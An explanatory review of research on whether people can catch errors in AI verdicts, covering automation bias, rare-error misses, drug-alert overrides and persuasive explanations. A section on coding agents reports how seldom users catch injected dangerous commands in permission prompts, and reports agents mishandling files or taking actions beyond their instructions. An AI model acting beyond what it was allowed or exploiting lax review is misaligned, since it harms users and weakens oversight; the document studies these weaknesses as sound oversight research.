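Jain and colleagues measured accuracies on factual sentences of 75.1% for people and 87.7% for an AI. At those rates, if their errors are independent, the assistant is right in about 70% of disagreements. Someone who knows only these averages should side with the assistant whenever the two disagree, although she will be wrong about three times in ten. To justify a veto, she needs a reason to think that she knows more than usual about the item or that the assistant knows less, such as having a relevant energy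 bill in front of her.

This makes bias hard to study, because a person who follows good advice may be biased or sensible. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) dealt with the problem by using advice that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, for advice.

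In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as a proposed verdict does, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. They must have given up some answers they would have got right, as well as answering questions they would otherwise have declined. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

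Some participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI declined just 2% of questions and got 17% right, losing about 6 cents per question. People without it lost about 1 cent per question. Those with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, which made answering a sensible choice, but they were overconfident. When a later experiment reminded people of the payments before every question, those with the AI consulted it less often and declined 8% of questions instead of 2%. People without the AI, with the same payments, declined 41%.

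Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was bad. But participants used to good answers about films had little reason to expect an AI to fail on almost all six questions. The researchers also leave open whether "I don't know" would disappear as much with an assistant that is usually right. The experiments do show that people readily give a displayed answer instead of admitting ignorance, even when nobody asked for the answer. If a review system lets the owner abstain, she may seldom do so once a verdict is on the screen.

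### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested a more ordinary situation, in which the assistant was usually right and people had time to check. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each, spread over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation involving Lojban, a constructed language.

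For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and revised their estimate. GPT-4 was correct on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Next, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

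Participants without the research questions ended up right 74% of the time and those with them 73%, a difference well within chance. After about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than someone who had accepted every GPT-4 answer unread. The research had some value, since people moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But they also moved towards its wrong answers, and were more confident in them after the research than before.

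Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Whether that should raise their confidence depends on how good the search was. Take someone who thinks the answer is 75% likely to be right, and whose search would expose a wrong answer with probability $d$ and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing against it, her confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25(1-d)}.$$

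Finding no error in a search that would expose 80% of errors justifies 94% confidence. If the search would expose only 10%, which may be realistic for a layperson reading about surgery, finding none justifies only 77%. If people judged their searches correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers would fall, because some searches would expose the error. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they must have given too much weight to what they found, or to finding nothing.

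Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other causes, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research. A comparison group that researched the same questions without seeing an answer might also have moved towards the wrong one, if the sources were misleading or too difficult. One participant who couldn't understand the legal material wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This person seems to have deferred for lack of an alternative, rather than because they ignored contrary evidence. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

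The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence about current assistants. A newer model would probably get more of these questions right, which would make deferring to it more accurate, but laypeople might find its remaining errors even harder to expose. In an earlier experiment, the same team let 192 people freely question a still older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. People who also read an argument for each of the two answers reached 73%, which was not clearly different from the model alone.

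### A high score without any checking

These results seem to conflict with a well-known 2022 experiment. Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model, and this looked like evidence that ordinary people could supervise an AI that knew more than they did.

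Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, participants whose final answers were right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those whose answers were wrong. Accuracy was highest among those who had sent none. The team suggest that many people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

A person who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and could only guess at the rest. The model is right on 65, including 36 of the 60 she doesn't know. If she answers her 40 and defers on the others, she gets 76 right, though she catches none of the model's 24 errors on those 60. Once the model also answers her 40 correctly, she no longer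 improves the score.

The transcripts fit this account but do not prove it, since harder questions also lead to longer conversations. The pattern was absent on questions about long stories. Participants had only five minutes, which was too short to read a full story, so they could rarely have known the answer already. The reanalysis suggests that tests of a user veto should compare the user with a person who follows this rule, as well as with the assistant alone.

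### Help that works mainly when the assistant is right

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and focused on the questions where it was least confident, since a system would pass those to a person. The questions came from tests of knowledge, reading, factual accuracy and deception detection. Lay participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer.

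Accuracy rose from 28.4% without this help to 38.3% with it, slightly above the 37.7% the AI scored alone. The improvement came mostly from questions the AI got right, where people gained 17.4 percentage points. They gained 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, which could be chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If declining to adopt counts as a veto, the catch rate was 39% and the false-veto rate was 23%, which gives a sensitivity $d'$ of only about 0.5. The comparison to a veto is loose, because people chose among two suggestions and their own answer.

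Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between the gains as over-reliance, but the averages are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Even where the AI was wrong, people did no worse on average with its help than without it, although its suggestions led them away from a correct answer on some questions. The test had only 122 questions, and the 12-point difference between the gains has a rough 95% interval of −2 to 26 points. The "unassisted" group could also use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

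The study is more informative about why people agree. Suggestions helped when they made an answer easier to check, for instance by pointing to one passage in a long text. They did harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, which a careful person can solve alone but would rather not. People seemed to use the suggestions on these problems as a shortcut. They also appeared to fix on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The hotel owner might more readily accept a wrong total at the end of forty rows of costs than a wrong tariff with a link beside it.

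### Experts who move towards the number

Laypeople may defer because they have little else to go on, so experts are a harder test. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They judged every image without AI help and then, at least two weeks later, judged it again with an AI's estimate on the screen.

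The researchers measured anchoring by how far people moved. If $I$ is the first estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, the *weight of advice* is

$$\frac{F-I}{A-I}.$$

The measure is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it in full. On a related measure that always lies between 0 and 1, the experts averaged 0.51. They relied on the AI slightly more when they had only ten seconds, and more experienced experts relied on it less.

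Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate can improve accuracy. The average of two independent, equally good estimates is usually better than either, and the experts' estimates did come closer to the truth with the AI's help. But moving halfway can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. A common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose the true figure is 22%, the pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 36%. She rejects 36% as too high and settles on 28%, so she wrongly judges the sample adequate. A log of accepted and rejected conclusions would list the AI's figure as rejected, even though it changed her decision.

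Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong one after wrong advice. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one after correct advice. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how vulnerable experts were when the AI was wrong. But nobody judged the images twice without the AI, and experts' judgments in this task vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

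A much larger trial had a far better balance of gains and losses. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. Pathologists changed a wrong unassisted diagnosis to a right one in 477 of them and a right one to a wrong one in 32, and only 12 of those 32 involved adopting an AI error. The AI in the tumour-cell experiment made substantial errors on about half of the images, and an assistant that is rarely wrong has fewer chances to mislead anyone, so the two studies do not show that one group of pathologists was more vigilant than the other.

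### The effect of the AI label

The pathologists' experiment can't show whether they would have moved as far towards a colleague's estimate. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with teachers, who reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score labelled as either AI or human. Goulas and colleagues also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. They measured how far the teacher's revised score was from a fair one, and called this the grading fairness gap.

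The participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Silicon Canals describes one exercise in which the student got four of five parts correct and deserved an eight, but the score shown was five. The screen showed everything a teacher needed to see the mistake. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the gap was 22% larger when a harsh score carried the AI label. The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient scores.

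Every teacher saw a score first, so anchoring could affect both groups, but the label was randomly assigned and therefore explains the difference between them. This is unusually direct evidence that automation bias can weaken experts' corrections. The effect depended on the direction of the error, however. If teachers simply trusted machines more than colleagues, one would expect them to leave lenient AI scores standing too. The 22% is the relative increase in the remaining error, not the share of teachers who missed the mistake.

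### Reviewers who caught most of the mistakes

In the court study by Worledge and colleagues, law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. This is the best evidence that people can use an assistant's verdicts without automatically deferring to them. On six of the seven legal requirements, the students were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, although differences this small could be due to chance.

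Assisted students also remained willing to reject bad requests. When the amounts in two court documents did not match, they rejected 94% of the defective requests, while unassisted students rejected 61%. On the date of the last payment, the figures were 97% and 91%. Assisted students did slightly worse on the debtor's address, at 63% against 68%, but this is a difference of one case. They wrongly rejected fewer sound requests on most requirements, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

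The quotations and page links made the verdicts easy to check. The assistant first picked out quotations and tables, and the software discarded any it couldn't find in the original documents before the assistant wrote its recommendation. The students had also trained on real cases for 80 minutes. They were only 2.2 points out of 100 more confident than unassisted students, a difference that could be due to chance. In the film experiment, by contrast, access to an AI raised confidence by 46 points while accuracy fell.

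The study had few defective cases for several requirements, and each student reviewed only 12 cases, while court staff handle hundreds. It is still unknown whether the tool would work as well in a busy court.

### What separates the studies

Without help, the law students judged the cases correctly between 78% and 97% of the time, depending on the requirement. The freelancers who researched law, surgery and Lojban started out barely better than chance, with first estimates that correspond to a probability of about 54% for the correct answer. A person in that position has no basis for rejecting the verdict, so a veto would be a guess. This also explains why asking the freelancers for their own estimate first did little to protect them.

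The studies also differ in how easily people could check a verdict. A law student could compare a date with the sentence it came from. A layperson with a surgical question had to find the right source, understand it and recognise that it contradicted the AI. The pathologists were experts but had no quick check, because counting the cells would take too long in routine work, so they had to estimate by eye. Experience reduced their reliance on the AI but did not eliminate it.

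Expertise and evidence do not always protect a person from deferring to a verdict. The Greek teachers had both, yet they corrected harsh scores less when the scores carried an AI label. No study varied expertise, checkability and unassisted accuracy separately, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. The law students had an advantage over the freelancers in all three, and their assistant was also more accurate than GPT-4 had been for the freelancers.

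None of these experiments involved people judging work meant for themselves. The hotel owner might take more care than a paid participant because the money is hers, but she still wouldn't know heating engineering. She is in much the same position as the law students when she checks a tariff against a linked source, and her veto could catch a real error. But when she reviews the verdict that the whole report is sound, she is closer to the freelancers with a question about Lojban, and an evening of research may leave her more confident in a wrong verdict.

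## Volume, fatigue and rare errors

Most experiments on deference tested how people respond to a single verdict. The hotel owner has 1,000 to review, and a three-hour evening gives her about 11 seconds for each. At least four different causes could make her miss an error at verdict 700. Most people would call any of them tiredness, but each makes vetoes fail under different conditions.

The user may have too little time per item. If so, she misses errors from the first verdict onwards, mainly those that take more than 11 seconds to find. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, who put finishing the task ahead of understanding the output when they were short of time. The pathologists estimating tumour cells also relied slightly more on the AI when they had only ten seconds.

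Her attention may decline over the session, in which case she does well at first, gets worse as the evening goes on, and recovers after a break. She may not notice the decline, since some of the interviewees had reduced their checking without realising it at the time.

*Habituation* means that the user responds less to a prompt because she has seen many like it. It depends more on the number of similar prompts than on hours worked, so a night's sleep may not reverse it. A prompt that looks different may regain her attention.

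The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. When a user reviews an assistant's conclusions, the targets are the assistant's errors, so the effect depends on how often the assistant is wrong. It can affect even a rested user with no time limit.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Earlier vigilance research had used signals that appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work the image stays in view until the person moves on,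 so a momentary lapse need not cause a miss.

The effect also appears in expert work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so that half the cases were cancer, and they missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers. A test session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity could account for about half of the cancers that radiologists miss in screening.

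The same problem affects tests with planted errors. If the owner reviews 50 wrong verdicts mixed with 50 right ones, she will probably catch a larger share of the wrong ones than she would in ordinary use. A tester who wants a realistic catch rate has to spread the planted errors thinly, as Evans and colleagues did, and wait much longer for the result.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds that can shift when targets are rare: how much evidence a person needs before deciding that something is a target, and how long they search before giving up. The research consistently attributes most of the extra misses to a change in how people decide, with little change in their ability to tell targets from other items. False alarms usually fall as misses rise. The owner would likewise need stronger evidence before vetoing a verdict,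 so she would veto fewer wrong verdicts and fewer right ones.

More time does not necessarily help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe's group made people respond more slowly without increasing the number of rare targets they found. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did help.

In several tasks, the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they had been right. One of these tasks was to decide whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face, which resembles checking a figure against its source. Feedback apparently matters because people learn from it how rare the targets are. Nobody tells the owner whether her judgments are right, but each figure she traces and finds correct is evidence that the assistant is usually right. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories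 sometimes do the opposite and broaden a category as its members become rarer. If the owner did this, she might start to veto figures that differ from the source only by rounding.

Reviewers may also miss rare errors partly because rarity makes the work dull. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for the letter T among Ls 1,420 times, without feedback. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. The group with rare targets missed a larger share of them, and mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in the majority of analyses. The researchers could not assign people to let their minds wander, so its exact contribution remains uncertain. If they are right,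 rarity and declining attention are partly the same problem, and breaks could help with both.

Not every study finds this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy to produce it. Most of this research also concerns pictures, not written verdicts. The rarity of errors may therefore reduce the owner's accuracy only slightly when she compares a tariff with a linked source, but more when she has to notice for herself that something is missing from a long table.

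### A better assistant can make the user worse

As an assistant improves, its errors become rarer, so the user may catch a smaller share of them. More errors get through in total only if her catch rate falls enough to outweigh the drop in errors.

At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when half the images contain one, and 3 of 10 when 1% do. When targets are rare, people miss a much larger share of them but far fewer in total.

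A larger data set gives a less reassuring result. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. At those detection rates, if one kind of item were in 1% of bags and another in 0.1%, players checking 10,000 bags would miss 8 of the first and about 7 of the second. The comparison is between different items, and players may have known the rare ones less well, but it suggests that an assistant could make a certain kind of mistake much less often without much reducing the number that reach the owner's contract.

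Requiring stronger evidence for a veto can still be sensible. In the earlier example, the owner caught 30% of wrong verdicts and vetoed 2% of right ones, and reversing the verdicts she vetoed raised a good assistant's error rate from 2% to 3.4%. Suppose she notices that errors are rare and becomes more reluctant to veto, while her ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones stays the same. If she now vetoes 1% of right verdicts, she catches about 21% of wrong ones. Per 1,000 verdicts, she lets through about 16 of the assistant's 20 errors instead of 14, but wrongly vetoes about 10 right verdicts instead of 20. The final error rate falls from 3.4% to about 2.6%.

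This change is a mistake if a missed error is much worse for her than a false veto. It also does harm if the fallback is to discard vetoed items, because false vetoes then reduce accuracy only slightly, while the extra missed errors stay in the record. If she has become worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, perhaps because she is bored, she may catch only 20% of errors while still vetoing 2% of right verdicts. Reversing the vetoed verdicts then gives an error rate of about 3.6%.

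### Dismissed warnings and approved requests

Hospitals have long had to deal with too many computer alerts. Prescribing software can warn doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors may override the warning. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports that override rates in previous studies ranged from 49% to 96%. In a large teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. A single combination of blood thinners produced almost half of those alerts, and such repetition should lead to habituation.

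A high override rate does not show that doctors ignored good warnings, so *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed both how often doctors overrode alerts and whether they were right to. In the teaching hospital, pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, and the software often raised false alarms because it ignored facts about the patient. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, in practices that had already removed many unimportant alerts. It found 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

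Doctors also override many alerts when doing so takes effort. In the hospital with passwords, doctors had to contact a pharmacist, hear the reasons for the warning and get a password that changed daily before they could override an alert. They still overrode 65.3% of alerts. These doctors had heard the reasons for the warning, so carelessness is a poor explanation for most of their overrides.

A drug alert is a machine's conclusion that a prescription may be dangerous, and overriding it is a kind of veto. Fatigue therefore seems to produce too many vetoes in hospitals, whereas the worry about AI-assisted evaluation is that it will produce too few. The difference is that a doctor gets on with the work by dismissing the alert, while the hotel owner does so by accepting the verdict. If a review screen required her to write a paragraph for each acceptance but let her reject with one click, fatigue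 might lead her to reject good verdicts instead.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. Many ask the user for permission before they act, so they provide recent evidence about how people handle frequent approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show that users approved any dangerous commands, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%.

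Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they do not accept everything. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a request to run a single command, where the question is mostly whether the command is safe. They may reject a plan because they want something else.

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers weren't told which behaviour the study measured. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

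Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and they may have been less careful than people at work. The post does not report how many safe commands the testers rejected, so it gives a catch rate but no false-veto rate.

Declining attention and habituation would both predict the fall from 17% to 5%. Rarity could also contribute, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another harmless one. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different testers at different points rather than tracking the same testers over time. An experimenter could separate the causes by giving some testers a break after 50 prompts, changing the appearance of the prompts for others, and varying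 how often dangerous commands appear.

Some users give up the veto. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even a rested user with plenty of time could not judge such a request from the prompt.

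Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also gave reasons to doubt that repeated approval means growing trust. People could be approving out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with their work.

Fewer prompts do not automatically bring back careful review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants first wrote rules for which kinds of action an agent could take freely, which it had to ask about and which it could never take. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond their instructions than participants without such rules, but they approved more of these actions. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that the agent carried out under their rules. The number of prompts alone cannot explain this. One possible reason is that people who expected to refuse a kind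 of action could ban it in advance, leaving prompts for those more inclined to approve it.

### Reliance over weeks and months

A user may work with the same assistant for years, well beyond a single session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the proposed changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code per review. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

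Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The agents were updated during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a longer queue than slower reading. Without knowing how many faulty changes reviewers approved early and late, we cannot tell whether they became careless or correctly learned to trust the agents.

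Experience may also change how people supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without approval, but also interrupt them more often. They seem to skip some checks on single steps and instead intervene when something looks wrong. That could work well when they watch the agent's progress, but the hotel owner receives a finished verdict and has nothing to interrupt.

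*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises experiments that give more direct evidence of harm. In them, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems designed to support their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. A user veto faces a similar risk, because a proposed verdict is a direct answer. The article gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how fast reliance grew or how many errors people missed because of it.

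Over time, users may lose the skill they need for a veto. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators of a reliable system get little practice yet have to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing happens to people who oversee AI agents. They suggest watching for reviews that become shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. They also recommend checking whether users still ask for more information when the stakes rise. These warning signs do not prove carelessness, since a practised reviewer may also work faster.

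No published study appears to have followed original users as they ratified AI-assisted evaluations of their own work over months. The code reviewers come closest, because many had a lasting interest in the projects they reviewed, but they judged the code itself, not an assistant's verdict on it. Researchers are still working out how to measure the effects of repeated exposure, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for designing experiments. To learn whether the hotel owner's veto stays reliable over time, a researcher would have to measure her catch rate and false-veto rate in the first month and again much later, with errors about as rare as they are in practice.

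## Explanations that persuade

The hotel owner doesn't have time to check every verdict thoroughly, so an explanation can help her by making mistakes easier to find. Suppose the review concludes that a heat pump pays for itself in 8 years, when the true figure is 14. If the assistant prints its calculation under the verdict, she might notice that it subtracts the same government grant twice. If it instead writes a fluent paragraph about how efficient modern heat pumps are and how fast gas prices have risen, every sentence may be true, but none of them helps her find the mistake, and she will probably believe the 8-year figure more firmly.

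An explanation can therefore make an error easier to find, or make a conclusion more believable whether or not it is right. Many explanations do some of both. Comparing the catch rate with the false-veto rate distinguishes the two effects. If an explanation exposes errors, the owner catches more of them without vetoing more right verdicts. If it only makes conclusions more believable, both rates fall because she vetoes fewer verdicts, right or wrong.

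Overall accuracy does not always show whether an explanation is merely persuasive. When an assistant is usually right, a merely persuasive explanation still raises the owner's accuracy, because it makes her agree with the assistant more often.

### Early experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that explanations had improved people's decisions in several earlier studies, but that in all of them the AI was more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than with them. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

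On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy where the AI was right and lower it where the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The exception was the book reviews, where explanations helped when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes there were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less. Unlike the hotel owner, participants found out after every item whether they had been right.

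The participants' written answers help explain the results. In a sample of these answers, 29 people mentioned using the explanation to read faster, and only 17 mentioned using it to check the AI's reasoning. Highlighted words helped people answer faster but didn't necessarily speed up finding mistakes.

Explanations written by language models raised the same concern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 online workers check claims with a search engine or with a model's explanations. The workers over-relied on the model when its explanation was wrong, and Si and colleagues warned that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages.

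### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for these disappointing results. They argue that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if checking it takes clearly less effort than doing the task. Reading a few highlighted words saves little effort when the whole review is short.

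A simple formula captures the idea. Let $e$ be the chance that a verdict is wrong, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong one, $d$ the chance that a check would expose the error, and $k$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

$$k < e\,d\,L.$$

Suppose a figure in the heating report has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong figure would cost the owner €400, and a check would catch three errors in four. The check is worth €30 to her. Tracing the figure through the references herself would take an hour, which she values at €40, so she accepts the verdict unchecked. With a link to the right line of the tariff, the check would take about €3 worth of her time, so she would do it.

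A persuasive paragraph leaves $k$ unchanged but lowers her estimate of $e$, so she sees less reason to check. Checking is also less worthwhile when the assistant is more accurate. If only 1% of its figures are wrong, the check is worth €3, which barely justifies her time even with the link.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five maze experiments. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze, and the path crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which is one minus the catch rate.

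On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. On large ones, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When the explanation instead listed the steps in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did without an explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

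These experiments are good evidence that people check more when checking is easy and more is at stake if they miss an error. But every wrong explanation in them contained a visible mistake, so anyone who followed the path could find it. The hotel owner's review might contain sound arithmetic based on the wrong building size, or leave out noise. The maze experiments don't show how people respond to a wrong explanation that still looks right after they have read it.

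### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an explanation help. Their assistant, trained from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the usable runs as its confidence.

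The researchers took the 611 sentences on which the AI was least confident, out of 1,918, and divided them among the members of ten separate groups of about 72 people each. Their analysis focused on the 280 sentences from the earlier comparison, on which the AI was at most 62% confident and was right only 60.5% of the time.

Of the ten groups, one worked without AI help. Eight saw different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, with a warning that the information could be misleading. The last group saw arguments for both answers. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters for three of the displays.

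| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same evidence with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. A chart caption in the study puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the other two figures in the first row.

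Only the display that showed evidence without reasoning or a verdict clearly raised overall accuracy. It helped people on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no detectable harm on the others. Search results alone, without the selected quotations, made no clear difference for either group of sentences.

Adding reasoning and a verdict to the evidence helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. People who saw all three rejected about 45% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 14% of its right ones. Without help, people's answers contradicted 61.5% of the wrong verdicts and 28.7% of the right ones, though they never saw the verdicts. The corresponding sensitivity $d'$ is about 0.85 without help, 0.95 with the reasoning and verdict, and 1.2 with the evidence alone. Compared with no help, the reasoning and verdict therefore made people much more inclined to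 agree with the AI but only slightly better at telling when it was right.

The harm is better established than the benefit. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence, their accuracy on the cases it got wrong fell by far more than chance would explain. The overall gain from evidence alone had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of the nine worked, at least one result that strong would still appear by chance about one time in five, assuming the comparisons were independent.

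The results also complicate the explanation based on the effort of checking. Quotations should be easier to check than whole web pages, yet people took longer with every kind of help than without any. Evidence seems to have led them to read more.

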